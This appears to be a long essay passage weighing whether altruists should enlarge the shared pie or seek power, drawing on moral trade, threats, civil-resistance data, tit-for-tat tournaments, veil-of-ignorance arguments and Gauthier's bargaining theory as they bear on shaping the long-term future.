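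The distribution of power also affects what trade can achieve. If only a few people hold power, some moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. Under majority rule, the majority may ban something it barely cares about but a minority values highly, even if the minority would gladly have offered something in return for keeping it. Trade may also be easier before people become rich. Forethought points out that people who are not yet rich might give up their claims to everything else in exchange for modest comforts. Once they have those comforts, they may want something whose value to them does not diminish as they get more of it, and will be much harder to satisfy.

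### Threats

The ability to make binding commitments helps people trade, but it also lets them make threats. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources to a purpose he thinks worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas after a trade both parties think it is better.

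A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out, because it changes the fallback from which the parties bargain. In Tomasik's example, equally matched ecologists and welfarists agreed on a compromise worth about 63 to the ecologists and 61 to the welfarists. Now suppose the ecologists threaten to breed suffering animals if the talks fail. The welfarists' fallback drops from 50 to 20, while the ecologists' stays at 50. The Nash solution then gives the ecologists about 77 and the welfarists about 48, less than the 50 the welfarists could have expected from a fight without threats.

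Threats that people do carry out can be far worse. Suppose they use 1% of all resources. If bad things count no more than good things, the future loses about 2% of its value, because 1% of the resources produce harm instead of an equal amount of good. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm equals 100% of the possible good, which is more than the remaining 99% of the resources can offset. On such views, a world of many well-armed groups could be worse than no world at all, even if nearly all their bargains went well. Few people hold exactly this weighting, but MacAskill and Moorhouse add that suffering may take fewer resources to produce than the goods needed to offset it, which would have a similar effect.

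People who refuse on moral grounds to make threats are also at a disadvantage against people willing to make them, and may lose most of their resources to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. Since nearly every group has something that others could threaten, an effective ban would increase total value by almost everyone's standards. But a ban would be hard to draft, because existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not cover every threat that could destroy value. It would also need the consent of groups that expect to gain from making threats, and Forethought is not confident that they would accept one or that it would last.

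## Why widely shared aims attract more support

Bargaining involves rivals who can already help or harm each other. Most projects also depend on people outside any bargain, such as officials, recruits, other donors and experts, who help or hinder a project depending on what they think of its aim. MacAskill's first reason for enlarging the pie is a practical one based on this dependence.

Suppose the donor spends her ten million dollars on a network that tests sewage for new viruses. She needs permission from city governments, which have little reason to refuse. She needs engineers and virologists, and some will take a pay cut because they think the work matters. Other donors may contribute. Hospitals will tell her what they are seeing, and a scientist who spots a flaw in her methods will probably point it out, because he wants the network to work too.

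If she spends the money on getting her allies into office, each of these steps becomes harder. Officials from the other party look for grounds to refuse her, recruits come only from her own side, and rival donors match her spending. She has to hide her plans from opponents, which leaves fewer people who can point out mistakes in them. People who never wanted power may seek it to keep it from her, and they have a reason to act soon if they expect her side to grow stronger.

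Small differences at each step compound if a project can fail at any of them. A project with an independent 90% chance of getting each of four things it needs has a 66% chance of getting all four. If each chance is 60%, the project has only a 13% chance of getting all four.

*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes a passage in which Christiano said he was glad to work on a cause that most people believe to be good, because this helped when he needed approval for a project or wants others to join in. He thought the effect was large, since much of what altruists can hope to achieve depends on "the rest of the world being basically on board". Forethought adds that someone who gathers power in order to do good behaves, until she uses it, just like someone who gathers it for herself, so other people are right to be wary. By contrast, people can support a virus-testing network without judging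 its founder's character, because the network is useful even if she is vain or has odd opinions.

The Forethought essay also gives an example of how a bid for control can provoke resistance. A person might be so pessimistic about human decisions that she would rather hand the future to a superintelligent AI that may not share her values. MacAskill thinks her plan would fail even by her own standards, because other people would consider it too risky and take away her power to carry it out.

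But a project can benefit most people and still meet resistance. Forethought observes that decades of research have produced better voting methods than plurality rule, in which each voter picks one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. MacAskill knows of no major institution that has made much use of this research. He explains that new procedures are very hard to introduce because they change the balance of power. A few people who stand to lose can block a change if they hold a veto, even when many others would each gain a little.

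### Suspicion of longtermists

Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, already face some of this distrust, according to people sympathetic to them. In an online discussion among effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, one participant said that when longtermists say "we" should influence the long-term future, outsiders commonly misunderstand "we" to mean only longtermists.

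Other participants suggested reasons why longtermism alarms some people. Longtermists recruit, raise money and try to change laws, but so do students campaigning for drug reform, and few people find them alarming. Unlike those students, longtermists have a lot of influence for a small movement, much of it among academics, politicians and technology executives, and they make sweeping claims that most of society has not accepted. Their arguments are often long and quantitative, so listeners who can't check them have to decide whether to trust the speaker.

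These are impressions, and they may reflect which critics longtermists happen to read. One participant had collected responses to videos about longtermism from British teenagers applying for a fellowship, and did not remember the complaint coming up much, if at all. If the distrust is real, better wording probably won't remove it. Many people who sought power for themselves have believed they were acting "on behalf of everyone", which is the phrase someone proposed longtermists use.

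Longtermists also need support from each other, but they disagree about whether preventing extinction is valuable in itself, and those who care most about reducing suffering may doubt that it is. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) lists aims that both camps can share, including avoiding wars between great powers, keeping malevolent people out of high office, preventing a permanent totalitarian regime, and thinking carefully before adopting powerful technologies. Most people outside the movement would welcome these too. He also lists spreading concern for all sentient beings, including animals and future individuals. Longtermists largely agree on that aim, but Baumann notes that such views are uncommon in wider society, so outsiders could see it as an attempt to gain more influence at their expense.

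### Evidence from civil resistance

Some of the best evidence on whether broad support wins contests comes from campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or secede. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 such campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly or entirely on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

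Their explanation resembles the practical argument. More people are willing to join a campaign that does not require them to fight, and a larger campaign puts more pressure on the government. Soldiers and officials can change sides without fearing that the rebels will kill them. Supporters of the regime are also more willing to bargain with people who have not been killing their comrades. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

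The data support this overall comparison better than each step of the explanation. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether such defections happened. They also expected repression to help nonviolent campaigns by turning the public against the government, but when they analysed the two kinds of campaign separately, repression had no significant effect on the outcome of either.

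Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of these, 565 had ended, with the following results:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth attributes the difference mainly to participation, since nonviolent campaigns tend to be larger and to draw on more parts of society. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that authoritarian governments have almost always given way when 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, took part in a campaign's peak event. Activists have turned this finding into a "golden rule". According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth treats the figure as a rule of thumb, and most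 successful mass nonviolent movements never reached it. Campaigns may also be large partly because they are succeeding, since people are more willing to join one that seems to be winning.

Campaigns now succeed less often. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s the rate reached 65%. Chenoweth reports that since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

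Chenoweth attributes the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success more to changes in the movements than to governments having learned to infiltrate and divide them. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Organisers came to rely on marches they could call quickly through social media, and neglected strikes and slow coalition-building. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. The fall in participation fits the view that numbers matter, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in success it caused.

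Critics object to what the database leaves out. Stephan and Chenoweth themselves name missing failures as its main limitation, because a nonviolent campaign that a government crushes at the start may leave no record. But nonviolent campaigns would still have the higher success rate even if many of their failures were missing. For that rate to fall from 53% to the 26% recorded for violent campaigns, the database would have to omit slightly more than one failed nonviolent campaign for every nonviolent campaign it includes, and omit no failed violent ones.

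Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) raises a different problem. "Violent" in these data means something close to war, typically with at least 1,000 battle-related casualties, and the database does not measure riots, sabotage or other unarmed violence. About 40% of the campaigns that Chenoweth counts as nonviolent had a violent fringe. So the comparison shows that largely unarmed mass movements succeed more often than armed rebellions, but not whether a riot helps or harms a movement. Chenoweth cites separate research suggesting that street fighting usually does harm.

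Popular causes may also be more likely both to stay peaceful and to win. Chenoweth reports that the advantage of nonviolence remains after adjusting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, but those adjustments do not cover the popularity of the cause. If popularity explains the results, they are weaker evidence for nonviolence but stronger evidence for pursuing widely shared aims.

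The main difficulty for the donor is that these campaigns were struggles for power. A movement that overthrows a dictator takes his share of power, even if it is peaceful. The evidence suggests that even people who seek power do better when many others can join them and few have reason to fear them, but it does not compare seeking power with projects like pandemic prevention. The 2008 data also leave out major social campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, and the Commons Library notes Chenoweth's warning that the findings may not apply to movements with other goals. Plans for the distant future are even further from what the data cover, and a success that lasts two years may not last a century.

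Governments in these cases also needed soldiers to obey, officials to turn up and workers to keep the economy running, but that dependence may not last. Forethought expects the machine-learning community to lose most of its influence over AI companies once AI systems can do the research. If machines could replace soldiers and civil servants too, a ruler could ignore a movement that included most of the population. The practical argument for widely shared aims is therefore strongest before a lock-in, while anyone who wants control still needs other people's help.

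### Popular causes and neglected ones

A cause that attracts support easily may not need a donor's help. MacAskill illustrated this in the 2025 symposium by saying that the US would pay "over $1 trillion" for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. He based this on the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which the US government uses to estimate what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, a person would pay 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of dying. For 340 million Americans, the total is $3.4 trillion, a more specific figure than MacAskill gave.

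He did not expect anyone to spend such sums, but took them as a sign of how much hidden demand for safety there is. He expected people to act on that demand as the dangers became more obvious. Other participants doubted that the figure could be used this way. One saw it as a tool for helping a department choose between investments, designed for much smaller trade-offs. Governments are also inconsistent, spending far more to save a life in air travel than in disease prevention. And $3.4 trillion is more than a tenth of the country's annual output, while $40,000 is more than many families of four could afford. But even if the true figure is a hundredth of $3.4 trillion, it is still $34 billion, far more than the donor's ten million.

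MacAskill contrasted this with questions that almost nobody takes an interest in, such as how people should use resources outside the solar system. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) argues that improving futures in which humanity survives is a larger and more neglected problem than survival, though probably a less tractable one. Neglect can outweigh a good deal of difficulty. An extra million dollars adds 10% to a budget of $10 million but only 0.1% to a budget of $1 billion. If each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good within that field, the larger field would have to do roughly a hundred times as much good per doubling for the money to be equally well spent there.

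Whether this helps the case for seeking power depends on why a cause has few supporters. Sometimes the reason is that few people have thought about it. Forethought expects the ownership of other star systems to become a live issue only a few years before widespread settlement of space begins, so an early donor might need to persuade only a small community of experts. In the symposium, MacAskill recalled that the risk of an AI takeover once seemed to him too speculative to work on, and that there was almost nowhere to donate. Dozens of organisations now work on reducing that risk or the danger from engineered diseases. So a cause with few supporters can still be one that most people would welcome once they understood it.

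Other causes have few supporters because many people oppose them. MacAskill accepts that the best course may sometimes require sacrifices from people who are alive or powerful today, and that they will resist. A cause with $10 million behind it and $90 million against it is poorly funded, but a donor who joins it is entering a contest with $100 million committed across both sides. Neglectedness is a good reason for her to look beyond popular causes, but a much weaker reason to fund a bid for control.

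### When someone else prepares to take the pie

Broad support can also leave people open to exploitation. A reader commenting on *Considerations for growing the pie* argues that the most successful people often persuade everyone else to grow the pie while preparing to take it themselves. The reader gives the example of OpenAI, which recruited talented people to build AI for the benefit of humanity and later became, in the reader's view, a closed company run for profit. The same could happen to the donor's virus-testing network if its director sold the data and dismissed the scientists who had built it. Forethought concedes that well-meaning people can easily trust bad actors too much.

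The LessWrong post recommends at least some reciprocity, and includes the joke that people have a moral obligation "not to be eaten". The classic evidence for reciprocity comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. People submitted programs that played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never outscore its opponent, but it did well overall by cooperating at length with programs that would cooperate and limiting its losses to the others.

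In the earlier game, each group got 70 if both enlarged the pie and 50 if both took. A group that plays tit for tat against one that always takes gets 45 in the first round and 50 in every later round, so it loses only 5 in total by trusting at first. Two groups that both play tit for tat each get 20 more per round than they would if both took. A group that takes from a tit-for-tat player gains 5 immediately, but then loses 25 in the next round if it returns to enlarging the pie, or 20 in every later round if it keeps taking. On average, taking loses more than it gains if each round has more than a one-in-five chance of being followed by another.

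Later research showed that tit for tat is not always the best strategy. Its success depended partly on which other programs people had entered. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but came 24th in the second. Mistakes are a more serious problem. If one tit-for-tat player accidentally takes, the other retaliates, and the two punish each other in turn until another mistake changes the pattern. In the game above, even rare mistakes would eventually reduce their average from 70 to about 60.

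The usual remedy is to forgive some offences at random. In a long game with these payoffs, a group could forgive almost four offences in five before an opponent would gain by taking from it. If it forgave every offence, an opponent could get 75 every round by taking from it.

Organised groups can also beat individual reciprocators. At an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Some then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of their teammates, and the team took the top three places. Reciprocity also cannot deter a faction that is able to take everything permanently, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Other groups have to stop such a faction in advance.

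The commenter on LessWrong suggests free software licences and cooperatives as ways of doing this. The best-known free software licence is the GNU General Public License, which the programmer Richard Stallman wrote in 1989. It lets anyone use, copy and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the source code under the same licence, an arrangement called *copyleft*. If a project's leader shuts out the volunteers, they can carry on from the last free version, and no outside company may sell a closed version of their work.

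Volunteers lose some of this protection if they sign over the rights to their code. Whoever controls the rights to all the code can release later versions on different terms, as the database company MongoDB did in 2018 when it replaced a copyleft licence with a more restrictive one of its own. Linux, the operating system kernel, is much harder to relicense because thousands of contributors hold the copyright in their own parts.

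A cooperative usually gives each member one vote, however much money they have put in, so its founder can't simply dismiss the others and keep the business. But the members may vote to give up the cooperative for a payout. In the 1990s, several large British building societies, mortgage lenders owned by their customers, became banks and gave their members windfalls in shares or cash. Other people then opened accounts at the remaining societies, hoping to force more conversions. In 1997, Nationwide began requiring new members to give any windfall to charity. This left them with little to gain by voting for conversion, and Nationwide didn't have to tell loyal savers from opportunists.

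Such rules are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who could profit from breaking them. They can also give groups something new to compete for. Forethought worries that if major laws lapse unless legislators renew them, groups may spend huge amounts competing for influence just before each renewal. Copyleft and Nationwide's rule also rely on courts that the people they restrain do not control. A faction that has seized the government can ignore a judgment against it, unlike a company that loses a lawsuit for breaking a software licence.

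## What people would choose without knowing whose values will win

MacAskill's second reason for enlarging the pie relies on the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position or values they will have. The strength of this reason depends on what they would choose and on whether anyone who is not behind the veil has reason to care about that choice.

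### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1945 the economist William Vickrey proposed that people judge an economy by asking whether they would join it if they had an equal chance of ending up in each member's position. The economist John Harsanyi published the same idea independently in 1953 and later built a theory of ethics on it. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) sets out the argument step by step.

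The person choosing is a rational gambler who wants the highest expected *utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, scaled to match their choices between gambles. For example, someone who gives three outcomes utilities of 20, 60 and 100 is indifferent between the middle one for certain and a coin toss between the other two. If a society x has n members and the gambler has an equal chance of being each of them, its expected utility is

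W(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

If someone is equally likely to be any member of a society, her expected utility is the members' average utility, so she should choose the society with the highest average. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that this follows from rationality "without any additional ethical postulates".

John Rawls, the philosopher who made the veil famous, reached a different conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that people who know nothing about their position have no basis for assigning probabilities to it, equal or otherwise, so they should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule called *maximin*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls advised people using this rule to choose as if an enemy would assign their place in society. He argued that they would secure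 equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

Suppose one society has nine members with a utility of 80 and one with 10, and another has ten members with 60 each. Average utility is 73 in the first and 60 in the second, so Harsanyi prefers the first. Under maximin, the second is better. Other positions fall in between, such as Lara Buchak's, which gives the worst-off extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

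The two rules agree about the best outcome of the game in which two groups can each enlarge a pie or take from the other:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enlarge | 70 and 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One takes | 75 and 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Both take | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

Someone with an equal chance of belonging to either group loses nothing on average from the transfer of 15, because she is as likely to receive it as to lose it. But she does lose from the growth that the taker gives up. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree only about which outcome is second best. Harsanyi would prefer that only one group take, because the average is higher than if both do. Rawls, following maximin, would prefer that both take, because then nobody ends up below 50.

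### Hiding values as well as positions

A veil that hides only people's positions does little to discourage a struggle over values. Suppose the donor doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, but knows she will care most about the suffering of wild animals. She will want people who share that concern to control the future, even if she turns out to be poor and has no say in it herself.

Vickrey's version has this limitation, because his chooser keeps her own tastes. Mongin recounts that in 1955 Harsanyi required the chooser to have an equal chance of having each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" as well as their circumstances. The donor might then turn out to be a deep ecologist who treasures the ecosystems she had hoped to replace, so she would choose a compromise that gives both sides most of what they want over a race that gives one side everything.

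Rawls also hides people's values from them, but his choosers know less than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone in society wants, but not which person she is. Rawls's choosers know neither their own aims nor anyone else's. They do know that they will need liberties, opportunities and income to pursue whatever aims they have, so they choose rules that secure these.

Rawls hid people's desires from those choosing principles of justice so that unjust desires would not shape the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a segregated society in which many people have racist preferences. Someone who knows everyone's desires and wants to satisfy as many as possible will count the racist ones too. For Rawls, principles of justice come first and determine which aims people may pursue. The same problem arises when people with cruel aims compete to shape the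 distant future, since someone who is equally likely to have anyone's values is as likely to have theirs as any others.

The veil over values also doesn't specify how likely a person behind it is to hold each view. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% another, an equal chance of being any person gives the first view nine times the weight of the second. An equal chance of holding either view gives them the same weight, but then a movement could double its weight relative to others by splitting into two slightly different doctrines. Counting people avoids this problem but gives more weight to groups that recruit or have more children.

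### Measuring different values on one scale

Harsanyi's average also requires a common unit. Suppose group A rates one policy at 90 and another at 40, while group B rates them at 20 and 50. The averages are 55 and 45, so the first policy wins. But B could double all its numbers without changing how it ranks policies or gambles. The averages would then be 65 and 70, and the second policy would win.

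Both groups do better if both enlarge the pie than if both take, since each prefers 70 to 50 on its own scale. We don't need a common unit to see this. We do need one to judge the case where A takes while B enlarges, because A then gains 5 and B loses 25 compared with both enlarging. Someone who thought a unit of A's value mattered more than five times as much as a unit of B's would let A take.

Harsanyi knew that this was a problem. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens by conceding that critics had discredited the simple idea of adding up people's utilities. He turned to psychology for a solution. The chooser asks whether she would prefer one situation, under the influences that formed one person's preferences, or another situation, under the influences that formed another person's. This replaces imagining that she is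 someone else. Harsanyi thought that with enough psychological knowledge, everyone would answer alike.

Mongin doubts this, and gives an example based on a fable by La Fontaine. A rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker would each rather be the other. Both may understand perfectly what each life is like and still disagree about which is better. Behind the veil, each would calculate an average, but they would compare the two lives differently, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either's comparison.

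Mongin considers two ways to repair the argument. One lets choosers assign their own probabilities to being each person. This can give principled weights, but they may be unequal and may differ between choosers. The other treats utility as a measurable fact with causes that psychology can discover. Mongin replies that anyone who believes in such facts might as well argue from them directly, without the veil.

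Psychology helps even less with moral aims. We might use it to estimate how pleased an ecologist would be to hear that a wetland had survived, but she wants the wetland to survive even if she never hears about it. Another approach is to rescale each view so that the distance between its best and worst possible outcomes is the same. The result depends on which outcomes count as possible, even though the method looks fair. If a group learns of a possible catastrophe ten times as far below its best outcome as the old worst one, the differences between the old outcomes shrink to a tenth of their former size.

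Rawls avoids the problem by counting liberties, opportunities and income. The equivalent for the distant future might be giving everyone an equal share of its resources. That is simple, but it doesn't account for how much a share is worth to different people, since some may be content with one solar system and others may want every galaxy.

None of these methods settles every conflict. The veil works best when a change benefits each group by its own standards, or when the losses are so much larger than the gains that the conclusion is the same at any reasonable exchange rate between their values. Preventing a pandemic meets one of these conditions for nearly every pair of value systems, but transferring galaxies from one movement to another often doesn't.

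### The king who knows he is king

In *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, another essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander points out that in reality there is no veil, "just a King" who knows he is king and wants to keep oppressing people. Likewise, a political movement that expects to win can say it doesn't care what it would have chosen if it had expected to lose.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection, that only agreements people have actually made can bind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls replied that the veil helps people work out what follows from moral beliefs they already hold, and creates no new obligations. If they think that wealth or race should not decide who has political rights, they should reject rules that only the wealthy or one race would accept. By contrast, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined people agreeing on a government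 while knowing who they were. Rawls thought such people would let a small class of propertied men hold all the political power, because those men could use their advantages to get favourable terms.

This reply gives a selfish king no motive to change. It is more persuasive to the donor, who says she wants a good future for everyone. But she may accept that her own comfort matters no more than anyone else's and still deny that all moral views deserve equal weight. If she believes that suffering matters and that a particular god's glory does not, she will see no reason to imagine that she might have believed the opposite.

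Rawls meant the veil to apply to the basic institutions that everyone has to live under. People in a free society have no shared religious or moral authority to settle their disputes, so he thought they needed principles all of them could accept. On this view, the donor doesn't have to be neutral when she chooses a charity, but she does when she helps her allies write their view of a good society into law, since people who reject that view will have to obey it too.

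### Agreements made before anyone knew

Alexander looks for a reason that might persuade even a selfish king. He imagines a hundred men ranked by strength, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100. They meet in random pairs, the stronger man can always oppress the weaker, and a god enforces any agreement they make. If the victim loses exactly what the oppressor gains, Mr. 25 has a net loss of 50 units over a hundred meetings and would like a ban on oppression, while Mr. 99 has a net gain of 98 and would not. But even Mr. 99 would welcome a ban on cruelty that takes a hundred times as much from the victim as it gives the oppressor, because without the ban he would gain 99 units over a hundred meetings and lose 100.

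Nobody from Mr. 2 up would sign such a ban, though it may seem that everyone except Mr. 100 would. Mr. 100 has nothing to gain from it, and he is the only man Mr. 99 has to fear. If Mr. 100 won't sign, Mr. 99 would be giving up his own cruelty in return for nothing, so he won't sign either. Mr. 98 can predict this and refuses too, and so on down to Mr. 2. Alexander calls the result "stupid", but it follows from his assumptions. Perfect enforcement doesn't help when each man knows that those above him have no reason to sign.

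They would have signed before they knew their ranks, because each man would then expect to be the oppressor in half of his meetings and the victim in the other half. Under a ban on the extreme cruelty, he would lose 1 unit each time he was the oppressor and save 100 each time he was the victim. Even Mr. 100, knowing his rank, would have a reason to sign if strength did not guarantee victory, a variation Alexander suggests but does not work out. If each man's chance of winning equalled his share of the pair's combined strength, Mr. 100 would lose about three fights in ten. He would then gain from a universal ban on any oppression that harmed the victim more than about two and a quarter times as much as it benefited the oppressor.

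In *The Invisible Nation*, a companion essay, Alexander asks what people would agree to if they could solve every coordination problem. In his example, eleven commuters know that a runaway trolley will head for ten of them, and that the driver can divert it towards the eleventh. Before they know where they will be standing, each has a 10-in-11 chance of surviving if the driver diverts it and a 1-in-11 chance otherwise, so they all agree to ask her to divert it.

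Alexander then applies this to school bullies. Victims with something to offer, such as skill at repairing computers, can trade it for being left alone. For victims with nothing to offer, he suggests asking two-year-olds to sign a pact against bullying before they know which group they will join. If the bullying is racist, some toddlers already know they are safe, so he imagines having them sign in the womb.

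Nobody has signed such a pact, but some decision theories tell people to keep commitments that they would have made earlier. In a passage quoted in *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), Alexander imagines a poor man asking a rich man for charity on the grounds that he would have given it to the rich man if their positions had been reversed. Alexander admits that the poor man may have made this resolution only after learning that he was poor. In *The Invisible Nation*, he also notes that such reasoning could justify almost anything. For example, people in the womb might promise to devote their lives to creating a race of lizardmen, for fear that lizardmen already rule the world and torture anyone who refused to promise.

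Agreements that people really make while the outcome is uncertain avoid this difficulty, and they don't require complete ignorance. In the game with two groups, suppose that one of them will soon be able to take from the other without retaliation. The taker will get 75 and the other 45, unless they make a binding agreement now that gives each of them 70. A group with a probability p of becoming the taker should sign if

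75p + 45(1 − p) < 70

which is true whenever p is below five-sixths. Even a clear favourite may therefore want an agreement. But if neither group values the growth, the payoffs become 65 for the taker, 35 for the other and 50 each under the agreement. The threshold then falls to one half, and the favourite refuses.

Countries could agree on who can own other star systems before knowing who will be able to settle the galaxy. Forethought suggests international rules that would take effect only later, for instance once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. But some countries already have more reason than others to expect an advantage. SpaceX has driven down the cost of reaching orbit, and since 2015 American law has allowed citizens and companies to own what they extract from asteroids. The United States may already think it is too likely to claim other star systems to sign an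 agreement limiting its claims.

### Fair bargains between people who know who they are

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to do without the veil of ignorance in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The people in his theory know their talents and social position and may care only about themselves. He argues that they will still do best by becoming *constrained maximisers*, who keep to the terms of a fair bargain even when they could gain by breaking them, as long as they expect others to do the same. Straightforward maximisers break the terms whenever they would gain by it.

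In the game, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 70 each, while two straightforward maximisers get 50 each. A straightforward maximiser who fools a constrained one gets 75 and leaves them with 45. Suppose that half of all players are of each type, that players meet at random, and that constrained maximisers take whenever they don't trust the other player. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximisers average 57 and straightforward maximisers average 55. If straightforward maximisers fool them 60% of the time instead, the averages are 56.5 and 57.5. With these payoffs and equal numbers of each type, constrained maximisers do better if they recognise each other more than one and a half times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them.

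The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says he is happy to act on such dispositions in some cases, and doesn't much mind whether anyone calls it rational. His first objection is that Gauthier wants people to keep the terms they would have reached in a negotiation that never happened. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you tear out your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You might sensibly press it. But if you never pressed it, the fact that you would have is no reason to tear out your hair now, and Gauthier needs to explain why his imaginary bargain is different.

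Carlsmith also doubts that the bargain would be as fair as Gauthier hopes. Gauthier forbids threats, and he doesn't let people bargain from advantages they gained by making others worse off than if they had never met. The weak can refuse any deal that starts from such advantages, but Carlsmith points out that the strong can just as firmly refuse any deal that excludes them, so it is unclear why the strong would accept the restriction.

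A third worry is that the theory gives the wrong reason for being good. According to the theory, an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun is making a mistake because a different policy would have served him better, and the man's pain matters only indirectly. Carlsmith once thought this objection decisive but now gives it less weight, partly because Gauthier is looking for a reason that applies even to people who don't care about the man at all.

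He concludes that Gauthier has found something valuable, which might be better called cooperation, but has not rebuilt ordinary morality. People who recognise each other as fair bargainers can agree on terms they would both accept without first fighting over them. For the donor, this is a reason to be known as someone who keeps fair bargains even after her side has become the stronger one. This reason applies only to people whose cooperation she needs.

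### Those who cannot bargain

Carlsmith thinks this limitation is real and bad. In his example, two men called Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or give two to the other. Big can also burn Little alive and get three happy days. If they cooperate, each gets two. Big is an egoist, so he prefers to burn Little, and nothing in Gauthier's theory rules this out. If Little had less to offer, Big would burn him for an even smaller gain.

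Behind a veil of ignorance, Big would have to consider that he might be Little. Even if burning only deprived Little of his happy days, it would lower the average from 2 happy days to 1.5. Little's pain makes burning a far worse choice. Maximin also rules out burning, since nobody would accept Little's place.

Future people are in Little's position, because they can do nothing for anyone alive today. In a bargain, their interests count only if one of the bargainers cares about them. Rawls takes their interests into account by having his choosers assume that earlier generations followed whatever rule the choosers now adopt. Each generation should then save as much for the next as it could reasonably expect earlier generations to have saved for it.

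A veil of ignorance protects only those beings the choosers might turn out to be. Rawls's choosers represent people with a sense of justice and a plan for their lives, so his veil leaves out animals. The LessWrong post *how the veil of ignorance grounds sentientism* extends the veil to every conscious being. If each of them counts equally, present-day humans have only a tiny share of the total weight. Wild animals vastly outnumber them, and Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital.

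The choice also depends on whether the veil covers people who may never exist. Suppose one future has a billion people with wellbeing of 90 each, and another has a trillion people with wellbeing of 89 each. Someone who knows she will exist prefers the first, because its average is higher. But if she is equally likely to be any of a trillion possible people, and not existing counts as 0, her expected wellbeing is 0.09 in the first future and 89 in the second. A donor who wants to fill the galaxies with happy people can appeal to the veil only if it covers possible people.

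Bargaining can give people who care about the powerless a strong reason to seek influence. If two powerful groups agree to own digital workers and share the profits, both gain, so the pie grows by the standards of everyone who took part in the deal. A campaigner who wins the workers legal rights takes something from both groups, but if the workers can suffer, she may be enlarging the pie as judged from behind a veil of ignorance that includes them. The workers may be unable to make the case themselves. MacAskill expects the companies that build such minds to train them not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

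## Whether to cooperate when the other side cannot repay

Bargaining gives a powerful group no reason to be generous to people who can never help or harm it. Some decision theorists think the group may have a reason anyway, because its choice can be evidence of what others will choose. *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes a puzzle from Christiano that illustrates the idea. You can seriously harm a confederate for your own gain, and he can do the same to you. Should you do it? What if he is a perfect copy of you, created X seconds ago and living separately since? How large does X have to be before you defect?

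Suppose you and the copy play the earlier game of enlarging or taking, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. If both enlarge, each gets 70. If both take, each gets 50. If only one takes, the taker gets 75 and the other gets 45. When X is zero, you are identical minds in identical rooms and will do the same thing, so you will get either 70 each or 50 each. A minute later, you may have noticed different things about your rooms, but probably nothing that affects the decision. After twenty years, one of you might be a monk and the other a banker, and you might choose differently.

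### What a choice causes and what it reveals

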